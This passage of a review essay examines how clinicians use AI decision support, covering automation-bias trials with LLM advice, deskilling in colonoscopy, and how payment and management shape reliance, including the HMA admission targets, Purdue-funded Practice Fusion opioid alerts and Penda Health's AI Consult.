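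A physician who does keep looking may still anchor on the suggestion, meaning that the first answer she sees affects how she interprets later evidence. After reading "pneumonia", for example, she may see a faint shadow on the X-ray as infection. Xu and colleagues tested this in a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own opinion, especially when an LLM's explanation came with it.

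The same study contains evidence against this view. When the AI was wrong, a fluent explanation lowered the accuracy of members of the public by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu suggests that experts can compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know, while novices treat the reasoning as part of the evidence.

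A physician may also accept a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia from the software because the mistake can feel shared, whereas she alone would be responsible for an error she made by overruling it. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments described here isolates it from the other mechanisms.

Time pressure makes it harder for clinicians to check AI advice. A triage nurse who opens the record to verify a suggested urgency level uses a minute that the next patient may need. Nurses are therefore most tempted to accept a suggestion unchecked when the department is full, which is also when a mistake may take longest to be noticed.

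Loss of skill takes longer to develop. A physician who lets software interpret every difficult case may eventually become worse at interpreting them herself. By then, more time or a reminder to be careful wouldn't help her much, because she could no longer recognize the software's errors.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

A common remedy for unreliable LLMs is to have them cite sources so that physicians can check the answers. Chanda and colleagues tested what physicians do with those sources in their August 2026 study, which is also the source of the two reliance measures used earlier. Their system searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages. An LLM then answers the question from those passages and lists the ones it used.

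The 46 dermatology physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician judged whether each cited passage contained enough information to support the LLM's answer before deciding whether to change their own answer. The LLM generated the wrong answers itself, and the researchers did not tell the physicians that some answers were wrong.

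Accuracy rose by almost 12 points overall. 37 physicians improved and only one got worse. But the rates of switching rightly (64.3%) and standing firm (64.6%) average out a large difference that depends on what the physician thought of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the LLM's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right: she switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
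| Physician right, LLM wrong: she kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when its citations looked weak. When a citation looked good, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. (They also changed 6 right answers to wrong ones when the LLM had been right, so its advice cannot explain every harmful change.)

The physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously. When most of those rating a question thought at least one citation supported the LLM's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. A cited passage can still cover the right disease and drug without settling the question. In an invented example, an LLM recommends doxycycline for a pregnant woman with rosacea and cites a guideline that calls doxycycline an effective treatment for rosacea. The citation is genuine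 and the statement is true, so a physician who checks only whether the source matches the answer will find that it does. But the passage doesn't mention pregnancy, when physicians generally avoid the drug.

The evidence that citations caused the mistakes is weaker than the table suggests. The bottom row contains only 48 decisions. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing the LLM's answer, so some may have judged the passages generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so they could not separate the two explanations. They also had no group that answered twice without the LLM, so part of the overall gain could come from taking a second look. On the other hand, the study made physicians rate every passage, while a physician on a busy ward may not open the sources at all.

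### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

LLMs are often right, so researchers studying reactions to bad advice sometimes plant the errors themselves. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this before LLMs were common in hospitals, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some of the accompanying AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

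Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased predictions lowered that by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction, which should have helped them see that the model was using irrelevant features. The difference between the two results could easily be chance.

A 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan extended this research to LLMs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

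Researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians in a study and left the other half's error-free. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups scored the same on the three unaltered vignettes, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so haste was probably not the main cause. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice in the first group rather than harm from bad advice in the second.

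A larger trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained to use AI six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Both groups received the errors, but one also saw cues about how reliable the advice was, and that group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result suggests that physicians without the cues missed errors they could have caught, but it doesn't measure how much harm the wrong advice did.

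Wrong AI advice may hurt novices without correct advice helping them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive different kinds of AI explanation or none. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

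### Advice that physicians adapt

All these trials treat advice as either accepted or rejected. Treatment decisions often have more than two options, and a physician can take part of a recommendation and change the rest. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues studied this with 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026).

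The physicians planned the next four hours of treatment for patients with sepsis. They chose how much intravenous fluid to give, or whether to remove fluid, and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Each physician worked through four to six difficult cases and had AI advice for all but one. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. Five sepsis specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance, without seeing the AI's output.

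Much of the advice was poor. Using records from 6,928 earlier patients, the researchers had estimated that the AI chose better overall than the original clinicians, but this advantage shrank or disappeared in some kinds of complex cases. In the experiment, a physician who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen one of the best treatments 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw those recommendations chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice. The improvement over no advice could be due to chance, but the physicians clearly did much better than they would have by copying the AI.

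Physicians seem to have done this by adjusting the recommendation. For example, a physician might give the recommended amount of fluid but add a drug to raise blood pressure. When the advice was poor, physicians chose a treatment one step away from it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice, although this increase was not statistically conclusive. These nearby treatments were among the best much more often than treatments further away were. But there were only six cases, so that may depend on where the best treatments happened to lie.

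The study also contains signs of overreliance. Seeing a recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not clearly larger when the advice was good. Offering several options should have left physicians freer to think, but it did not help. Physicians who saw treatments to avoid became less likely to choose them, even when they were good. Several physicians found conflicting options frustrating, while a few of those who saw a single recommendation said it made them think harder. One felt as if someone were judging the decision, not as if the software had taken responsibility for it.

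A hospital would miss most of this influence if it measured only how often physicians agreed with the AI. Seeing a single recommendation changed many physicians' decisions, including some that count as overrides. But these physicians still chose something other than the recommendation 73% of the time, so a hospital that looked only at its logs might conclude that they had ignored the AI. To detect the changes, a hospital needs to know what similar clinicians choose without advice. To judge whether the changes helped, it also needs to know how good each choice is.

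Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument in an earlier position paper, *Over-Relying on Reliance*. They warned that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when an AI is useful to clinicians.

### Losing the skill to disagree

The best-known evidence on loss of practice comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists at four Polish centers performed without such a tool after they had started using one.

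In the three months before they began using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The researchers suggest that the endoscopists had become less attentive or less skilled when working without AI.

The study was observational, and other things could have changed between the two periods. The patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. The endoscopists were also busier in the second period, when they performed nearly 1,400 colonoscopies, counting those with AI. Tired endoscopists might find fewer adenomas even if they had never used the tool. Three months is also a short time for an experienced specialist to lose a skill. If the endoscopists had just got used to waiting for the software's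 marks, they might recover after a few weeks without it.

A better comparison would include similar endoscopists who never used the AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what they call the skilling effect in this way:

skilling effect = average outcome when people lose a tool they have been using − average outcome at the same time if they had never used it

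A negative skilling effect means that using the tool has made people worse at working without it. Suppose detection fell from 28% to 22% among endoscopists who had used the AI, and from 28% to 24% among similar endoscopists who had not. The skilling effect would be −2 points, and the other 4 points of the drop would have some other cause. These two parts cannot be separated in the Polish study because it compared the same centers before and after they introduced the AI.

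Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning when people start and stop using a tool, with some using it throughout and others never. This would also measure habituation, the difference between someone's performance when they first use a tool and after long use. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure. A study in which clinicians answer 16 questions in half an hour can detect automation bias, but it can't show how five years of using the software would affect their judgment.

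Loss of skill can also make overreliance harder to detect. The usual measure counts only cases in which the clinician's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. If she can no longer reach the right answer alone, she and the software are both wrong, and the case is not counted. She could therefore appear to resist bad advice as well as before, even though she protects patients from it less often.

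### Planted errors and real patients

Defenders of the software can reasonably object that it makes errors far more often in these experiments than in hospitals. In the LLM trial in Pakistan, half of the vignettes shown to one group contained planted errors, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score on a case by 28 points, as the Pakistani result roughly implies, a tool that is wrong once in 20 cases lowers the average score by 1.4 points. Even a small benefit in the other 19 cases could outweigh that.

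But rare errors may be harder to catch, and overreliance also appears when the errors are the AI's own rather than planted. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and left GPT-4's mistakes unaltered. When GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in about 25% to 31% of cases. When it listed five possible diagnoses with a wrong one at the top, they gave that top diagnosis in 63% to 80%. Some would have made the same mistake without help, and GPT-4 was not wrong on exactly the same cases in each format. Even so, the range suggests that no single rate of overreliance applies to clinicians, or even to radiologists using GPT-4. Step-by-step explanations worked best in that study, raising accuracy by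 12.2 points compared with using no LLM.

A physician with a real patient also has more at stake than someone answering questions for a study, so she has more reason to be careful. She can ask another question, order a test or call a colleague, and she may think again if she sees the patient get worse. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used AI drafts of replies to patients, and nearly always edited the ones they did use. This is evidence against the idea that busy people accept whatever appears on the screen. It is less reassuring about diagnosis, because a physician usually knows what she wants to tell a patient, and an edited draft can still contain an error she missed.

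Most vignettes leave out the interruptions and queues that clinicians face at work. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained clinicians, but they cannot establish how many patients it harms. Bad advice can also be deliberate. Practice Fusion, an electronic-records company, took a drugmaker's money to show physicians prompts that favored opioids.

### How both complaints can be true

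In the study with citations, physicians missed more than three times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice, although the study is usually used as an example of the latter. They failed to switch to the LLM's answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where it was right and they were wrong, and gave up their own answer in 17 of the 48 where they were right and it was wrong. If they had copied the LLM every time, they would have scored about 87.5% instead of 82.6%.

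That result depends on the tool as well as the physicians. Imagine the same physicians had used a much weaker LLM, which alone was right in 48 decisions, while the physicians alone were right in 171. If they were as likely as before to switch or stand firm, they would have rejected good advice about 17 times and accepted bad advice about 61 times. A researcher studying the weaker tool would probably warn about automation bias, while one studying the stronger tool would complain that physicians were ignoring good advice, even though the physicians behaved the same way with both.

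Clinicians' behavior also varies with the type of tool. They learn to dismiss the sepsis alerts described earlier because the alerts interrupt them and are often false. By contrast, an LLM usually answers a question the clinician chose to ask, and it gives plausible reasons. But clinicians don't always defer to LLMs. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

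How easily a clinician can find an error depends on the task and the clinician's experience. A coder can check a suggested diagnosis against the physician's note, but nobody can verify a predicted discharge date when the software produces it. In triage, an experienced nurse may recognize a wrong suggestion that a new colleague, with less experience to judge it by, might miss.

The number of errors in each direction also isn't enough to decide which problem is worse. In an emergency department, 61 unnecessary blood tests might matter less than 17 missed heart attacks, and with a different tool the serious errors could come from clinicians refusing its advice.

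## The case that payment and management decide how the tools are used

A third view is that clinicians' trust in the software, whether too little or too much, explains only part of how they use it. By the time a clinician sees a recommendation, her hospital has chosen the tool, the risk score that triggers an alert, the option that appears first on the screen and the consequences for staff who disagree. Money influences many of those choices. If this view is right, teaching clinicians when to trust software will change little in a hospital that profits from admissions and disciplines nurses for ignoring alerts.

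### How payment changes an admission decision

Suppose a physician has a good estimate of a patient's risk and is deciding whether to admit him. Let:

- p be the probability that the patient will deteriorate
- B be the benefit of admitting a patient who would deteriorate
- C be the cost of using the bed, including the loss to the next patient who needs it
- M be the weight the physician gives to payment, which is positive if admission pays better

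B, C and M are all in the same units. The physician admits the patient if

pB − C + M > 0, or equivalently p > (C − M) / B

With B = 100 and C = 20, a physician who ignores payment (M = 0) admits patients whose risk is above 20%. For a physician who counts payment as 10 (M = 10), the threshold is 10%. The first physician sends home a patient with a 15% risk, because 15 − 20 = −5, and the second admits the same patient, because 15 − 20 + 10 = 5. Both could be using the same predictive model and trusting it completely. If an insurer often refuses to pay for short stays, M might be −10, which would raise the threshold to 30%.

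This makes the usual measures of reliance hard to interpret. Suppose the software recommends admission when a patient's risk is above 20%, but the physician's own threshold is 10% because her hospital rewards admissions. She will override the software for every patient with a risk between 10% and 20%, and a researcher reading the log might conclude that she distrusts algorithms. If the hospital reset the software to 10%, she would make the same decisions but agree with the software every time, and so appear to defer to it.

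Management can also make it harder to disagree with the software. Let D be the burden on the physician of overriding it, such as a form to fill in or a talk with her manager. When the software recommends admission, she sends the patient home only if she thinks the risk is below (C − M − D) / B. When it recommends discharge, she admits him only if she thinks the risk is above (C − M + D) / B. With M = 0 and D = 5, those limits are 15% and 25%. If she thinks a patient's risk is between them, she follows the software's recommendation even if she thinks it is wrong.

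The rule is weak as an explanation because some value of M will fit almost any decision. To show that payment matters, researchers need cases where the payment changed while the patients stayed the same.

### Bonuses for cheaper care

In *How do Doctors Respond to Incentives?*, Alexander (2017) studied a change of this kind in New Jersey. It involved no software, but it is good evidence of how physicians react when a hospital pays them to decide differently. Because Medicare pays hospitals by the stay but physicians by the service, hospitals gain from doing less and physicians from doing more. From July 2009, twelve hospitals tried to align these incentives by paying physicians a bonus when an admitted Medicare patient cost less to treat. The maximum bonus depended on the patient's diagnosis and severity of illness, and the share the physician received depended on how the cost compared with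 an earlier benchmark.

A physician could earn a larger bonus by ordering fewer unnecessary scans or by choosing her patients. The average physician treated patients at two hospitals, so Alexander could compare the same physician's behavior at a hospital that paid the bonus and at one that did not. Physicians became more likely to admit patients who could bring a high bonus, and they steered healthier patients to the participating hospitals. Among equally ill patients, Alexander found no sign of lower costs, shorter stays or fewer scans.

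In an invented example, two patients have the same diagnosis and severity grade, but one will cost $8,000 to treat and the other $12,000. If the physician sends the cheaper patient to the hospital that pays bonuses and the other patient elsewhere, she earns a bonus and the participating hospital's average cost looks low, but total spending is still $20,000. An early evaluation published by AHRQ compared admitted patients before and after the program began and reported savings of 8% per admission, which helped to justify expanding the program. Alexander reproduced the savings with the same method but found that they disappeared in a more careful comparison.

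The bonuses clearly affected decisions, so the study supports the view that payment matters. It gives less support to the idea that managers can use payment to control the result. A hospital that paid clinicians for agreeing with software might get similar behavior. For example, a nurse can influence a triage model's recommendation through the vital signs and complaint she enters, so she could raise her agreement rate without changing her judgment of any patient.

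### Admission targets at Health Management Associates

Health Management Associates (HMA), a Florida company that ran about 70 hospitals, used cruder pressure. In September 2018, after a larger hospital chain had bought HMA, the US Department of Justice announced that HMA would pay more than $260 million to resolve criminal and civil cases.

According to the Justice Department, HMA admitted in the criminal settlement that it required its emergency departments to admit between 15% and 20% of all patients, depending on the hospital, and 50% of patients aged 65 or over. It also admitted that the targets were meant to increase revenue and that executives and administrators pressed physicians to comply, sometimes by threatening to fire them. A subsidiary that had run a hospital in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit health care fraud, and prosecutors agreed not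 to charge the parent company if it kept to the terms of their agreement.

The civil settlement covered allegations that HMA had paid for referrals and billed for inpatient stays that patients did not need. These remain allegations, because a company can settle such claims without a court finding it liable.

Former employees claimed in lawsuits and in a 2012 report on CBS's *60 Minutes* that HMA had set up its emergency department software to order tests automatically and to challenge physicians who tried to send home a patient who met its admission criteria. HMA denied the accusations at the time. According to a 2014 *New York Times* report, one lawsuit alleged that daily scorecards showed physicians in green if they met the target for older patients, yellow if they were close and red if they were failing.

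A target like this sets the number of admissions in advance, instead of letting patients' risk determine it. Suppose 100 older patients arrive and 30 of them have a risk above 20%. A physician who used the 20% threshold would admit those 30. With a target of 50 admissions, she would have to admit 20 more who she thinks should go home, and a more accurate risk score would only help her choose which 20.

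The HMA case is strong evidence that managers can override clinical judgment, but weak evidence about the software's effect, because nobody seems to have measured how many admissions the prompts added. Physicians who feared for their jobs might have admitted the same patients without the prompts.

### Practice Fusion's paid alerts

Practice Fusion supplied electronic records software to medical practices. In March 2016 Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid OxyContin, agreed to pay the company about $1 million to add alerts that would increase prescriptions of Purdue's long-acting opioids. The physicians knew nothing about the payment. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) describes the scheme from federal court documents and estimates its effect.

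The alerts began in July 2016. They first prompted the physician to record a pain score, then displayed the patient's recent scores and a questionnaire about the pain. A menu of treatments appeared if the patient had reported a score of four or more twice within four months, or if the physician diagnosed chronic pain after the questionnaire. The menu included opioid therapy regardless of the patient's condition, alongside reasonable options such as non-opioid painkillers. It looked like ordinary clinical guidance, so it probably raised less suspicion than a message recommending OxyContin to everyone would have. The alerts appeared more than 230 million times before they stopped in spring 2019.

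Li and Zhou compared 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion under a federal program that paid them to use electronic records with about 52,000 physicians in the same program, specialties and areas who used other companies' software. The Practice Fusion users had chosen their software before the alerts existed, and physicians in the program almost never switched, so a preference for prescribing opioids is unlikely to explain which physicians saw the alerts.

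| Average long-acting opioid claims per physician per year | 2013–2015 (before the alerts) | 2016–2018 (during) | 2019–2021 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Comparison physicians | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups because regulators were warning physicians about opioids throughout this period. It fell less among Practice Fusion users, who started below the comparison group and finished above it. After adjusting for the physicians' patients, location and usual prescribing, Li and Zhou estimate that in 2016–2018 the Practice Fusion users made 5.9% more long-acting opioid claims than they otherwise would have. That is about 0.8 extra claims per physician per year, too few for a physician to notice in her own work. In 2019–2021, after the alerts ended, the difference was 11.6%.

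Li and Zhou tested several other explanations. If Practice Fusion users had been slower to give up risky drugs, their use of short-acting opioids, antibiotics and antipsychotics should also have risen relative to the comparison group, but none of these rose. The two groups had also followed similar trends before the alerts, although Li and Zhou had only three years of earlier data.

Repeat visits by patients who had become addicted do not seem to explain why the effect lasted. The number of patients receiving long-acting opioids rose by 2.8% during the alerts and 4.3% afterwards, while the supply per patient did not clearly change. The effect was also about as large among physicians who had moved to a new city or employer and so had many new patients, though the estimate for those who changed city is imprecise.

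Purdue also gave some physicians meals, travel and speaking fees, but accounting for those payments did not remove the effect of the alerts. Physicians who had received the payments cut their long-acting prescriptions by about 43% after Purdue stopped paying. The software seems to have influenced prescribing even after the alerts ended, which was not clearly true of the payments.

Li and Zhou think the alerts changed physicians' habits. In their model, 54% of the effect during 2016–2018 came from habits physicians had formed through earlier exposure, and the rest came from the alerts they were seeing at the time. That split depends on the assumption that each year of alerts strengthens the habit, so it is less certain than the overall effect.

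Physicians could have corrected such a habit if they had known about it. Practice Fusion's $145 million settlement made the scheme public in January 2020, but Google searches for the company did not jump. In states where people searched for it more, the lasting effect was smaller. Search volume is a crude measure of what physicians knew, but this pattern fits the idea that awareness helps. State limits on opioid supplies and databases of patients' prescriptions made no visible difference.

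This case supports the complaint about bad advice as well as the one about money. The alerts could work only because physicians trusted the menu, and Purdue's payment determined what was on it. In the admission rule's terms, M could have been zero for every physician even as the software made an opioid's benefit look larger than it was. Their trust was understandable, because the same software gave them useful warnings about allergies and drug interactions.

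### Coaching and rankings at Penda Health

Managers can use similar pressure to get clinicians to follow good advice. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, then complete a supervised internship, and often work without a senior colleague to ask. In February 2024 Penda gave them an LLM tool, AI Consult, that reviewed a patient's record when they clicked a button.

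*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But they often skipped the tool when a case seemed familiar, which is a problem if they have misjudged some of those cases.

Clinicians also seldom acted on the LLM's advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* and found that clinicians had changed nothing in 62% of them. The LLM gave potentially harmful advice in 115 cases, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67. Its advice reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases and failed to do so in 548. Clinicians therefore ignored a lot of good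 advice and accepted much of the bad, although follow-up found no patient harmed by the bad advice.

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that ran automatically. It showed a green tick for no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, but could leave their decision unchanged. Penda randomly gave this version to half the clinicians in each clinic. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to clinicians who had it with visits to those who did not, 39,849 in total. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

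At first the warnings had little effect. Penda measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, which it called "left in red." For clinicians without the tool, the software generated warnings in the background without showing them. The rate was 35% to 40% in both groups.

Penda then began managing how clinicians used the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers explained the tool's strengths and limits. Each clinician received her own left-in-red rate and her rank among her peers, and many were surprised by how they compared. The incentives Korom and colleagues describe were recognition and rankings rather than money. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

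| Relative reduction in errors with the tool | First month, without coaching | Next seven weeks, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment could easily be due to chance. Coaching may well have contributed to the improvement, but Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings during that first month, when slow responses meant some warnings came too late to be useful. Clinicians would also have become more familiar with the software by March. Because Penda did not randomly choose who got the coaching, nobody can say how much of the improvement the coaching caused.

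Another weakness of the error rates is that physicians judged them from the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. A stronger test is to have another clinician assess the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at two clinics in Nigeria.

Penda's colored warnings and individual rankings resemble the scorecards that the lawsuit described at HMA, with an important difference in what the score measured. Penda's red warnings did identify worse care. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the treatment warning stayed red, compared with 34% where it ended green. Still, they found no such error in about a third of the treatments left in red. The best tenth of clinicians with the tool reduced their left-in-red rate to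 0%, and some of them may have followed warnings they should have ignored. A ranking also rewards a clinician for rewording her notes until the warning goes away, whether or not she changes the treatment.

It is unclear whether patients benefited. In follow-up calls, which only about 40% of patients answered, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones, so patients' behavior isn't a reliable sign of good treatment.

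*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial that ran from April to July 2025 and was designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction partly because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. A small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

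The trial added no incentives for following the tool, though Penda's usual audits and feedback continued. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of their decisions unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that this uneven use may have hidden some of the benefit. Penda's experience is therefore fairly good evidence that management affects whether clinicians heed warnings, but it is not yet good evidence that heeding them improves patients' health.

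### Nurses, alerts and blame

Nurses often have less freedom than physicians to disagree with the tools. In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* described a sepsis alert that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received for a patient with leukemia. She thought the alert was false because leukemia can cause signs similar to those of sepsis. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis procedure unless a physician approved an override, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this carried some risk of infection and added to his bill.

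The article also reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against their patients' interests. Of those, 17% could override it on their own, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. The union is critical of AI in hospitals, and nurses with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how common this is. But it does show that some nurses who appear to rely on software are following their employer's instructions.

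Beebe could lose her job for ignoring a true alert, but nobody would blame her for following a false one and giving the patient an unnecessary blood test. In the admission rule, D would be large when the software recommends action and zero when it does not, so she would act on alerts even for patients she thought were at low risk. A case manager is in a similar position if her employer tracks how closely her patients' stays match a predicted length.

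A hospital may have good reasons for such a rule. Untreated sepsis kills, a blood test is usually harmless, and a nurse cannot always tell that an alert is false. The hospital could reasonably accept many unnecessary tests to avoid one missed case. But it should then count those tests as a drawback of its policy, and it cannot treat the nurses' compliance as evidence that they found the alerts accurate.

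Clinicians may also fear being sued. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and about 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who expects jurors to react like this has a reason to follow an AI finding that she doubts. The participants read a short description rather than sitting through a trial, so the gap may differ in a real court.

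### Payment for the software itself

Payment also influences which tools a hospital buys. Fee-for-service payment can discourage useful software and reward software that raises spending. Suppose a tool costs $5 per patient and lets an emergency department safely avoid 10 scans for every 100 patients. The department charges $300 for each scan and spends $100 to perform it.

| Effect on the department per 100 patients | Paid for each scan | Paid a fixed sum per patient |
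|---|---|---|
| The tool prevents 10 scans | Loses $2,500 | Gains $500 |
| The tool adds 10 scans | Gains $1,500 | Loses $1,500 |

Under fee-for-service, the department loses $2,000 in margin on the 10 scans it no longer performs, plus $500 for the tool. The insurer saves $3,000, so the tool saves money overall but leaves the department that has to buy it worse off. With a fixed payment, the department keeps the $1,000 it no longer spends on scans, which more than covers the tool. A tool that leads to 10 extra scans has the opposite effect, even if the scans help nobody.

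In the Penda trial, the LLM cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues see this as a sign that the tool could pay for itself. But if Penda earns a margin on the drugs it sells, patients and insurers get the savings while Penda pays for the LLM and loses some of its sales.

This may help explain why more US hospitals reported ambient scribes than clinical decision support in the 2025 survey, since a scribe can increase what a hospital bills. But scribes also save physicians from paperwork that many dislike, and the survey cannot separate the two motives.

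*Impact of Physician Payment Scheme on Diagnostic Effort and Testing*, by Elodie Adida and Tinglong Dai, models a physician who chooses how much effort to put into a diagnosis and whether to order a test. The form of payment can affect both choices. An insurer can see a test on a claim, but not how much effort went into the diagnosis. The same reasoning can be applied to AI. If an LLM saves a physician ten minutes of unpaid thinking, she can see more patients without losing a fee, but if it replaces a test she bills for, she loses income. Fee-for-service could therefore encourage her to use AI in place of her own judgment, where overreliance is a danger, and discourage her from using it to avoid unnecessary tests.

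Insurers can instead pay for the software directly. In October 2020 Medicare temporarily began paying hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for software that detects signs of stroke on brain scans. It started paying for AI analysis of heart tracings only in 2025, as Li and Zhou note, although the technology had been available for years. A fee for each use makes hospitals more willing to buy a useful tool, but it also gives them a reason to run it on patients who don't need it.

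Every alternative has a similar problem. A fixed payment per patient discourages wasteful tests, but it also rewards hospitals for skipping necessary ones. When payment depended on good results, physicians in New Jersey made their results look better by choosing healthier patients.

### When pay stays the same

Clinicians at Penda had the same employer and the same tool but used it at different rates, which suggests that payment and management do not explain everything. Agweyu and colleagues found in a review of records that in September 2024 clinicians used AI Consult in 80.6% of consultations at one clinic and 40.7% at another. Local managers may account for some of that gap, so it does not show that individual trust was the cause. But clinicians also responded differently to the coaching in 2025. Most reduced their left-in-red rates, while the rates of the tenth who ignored the most warnings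 got worse toward the end.

Practice Fusion's alerts had the largest effect, about 18% while they ran, on physicians who had made no long-acting opioid claims in 2015. Li and Zhou estimate that the effect disappeared for those who had made about three, and suggest that experienced prescribers relied more on their own knowledge. Some of the pattern could also arise because physicians with an unusually low count in one year tend to have a higher one later, whatever software they use.

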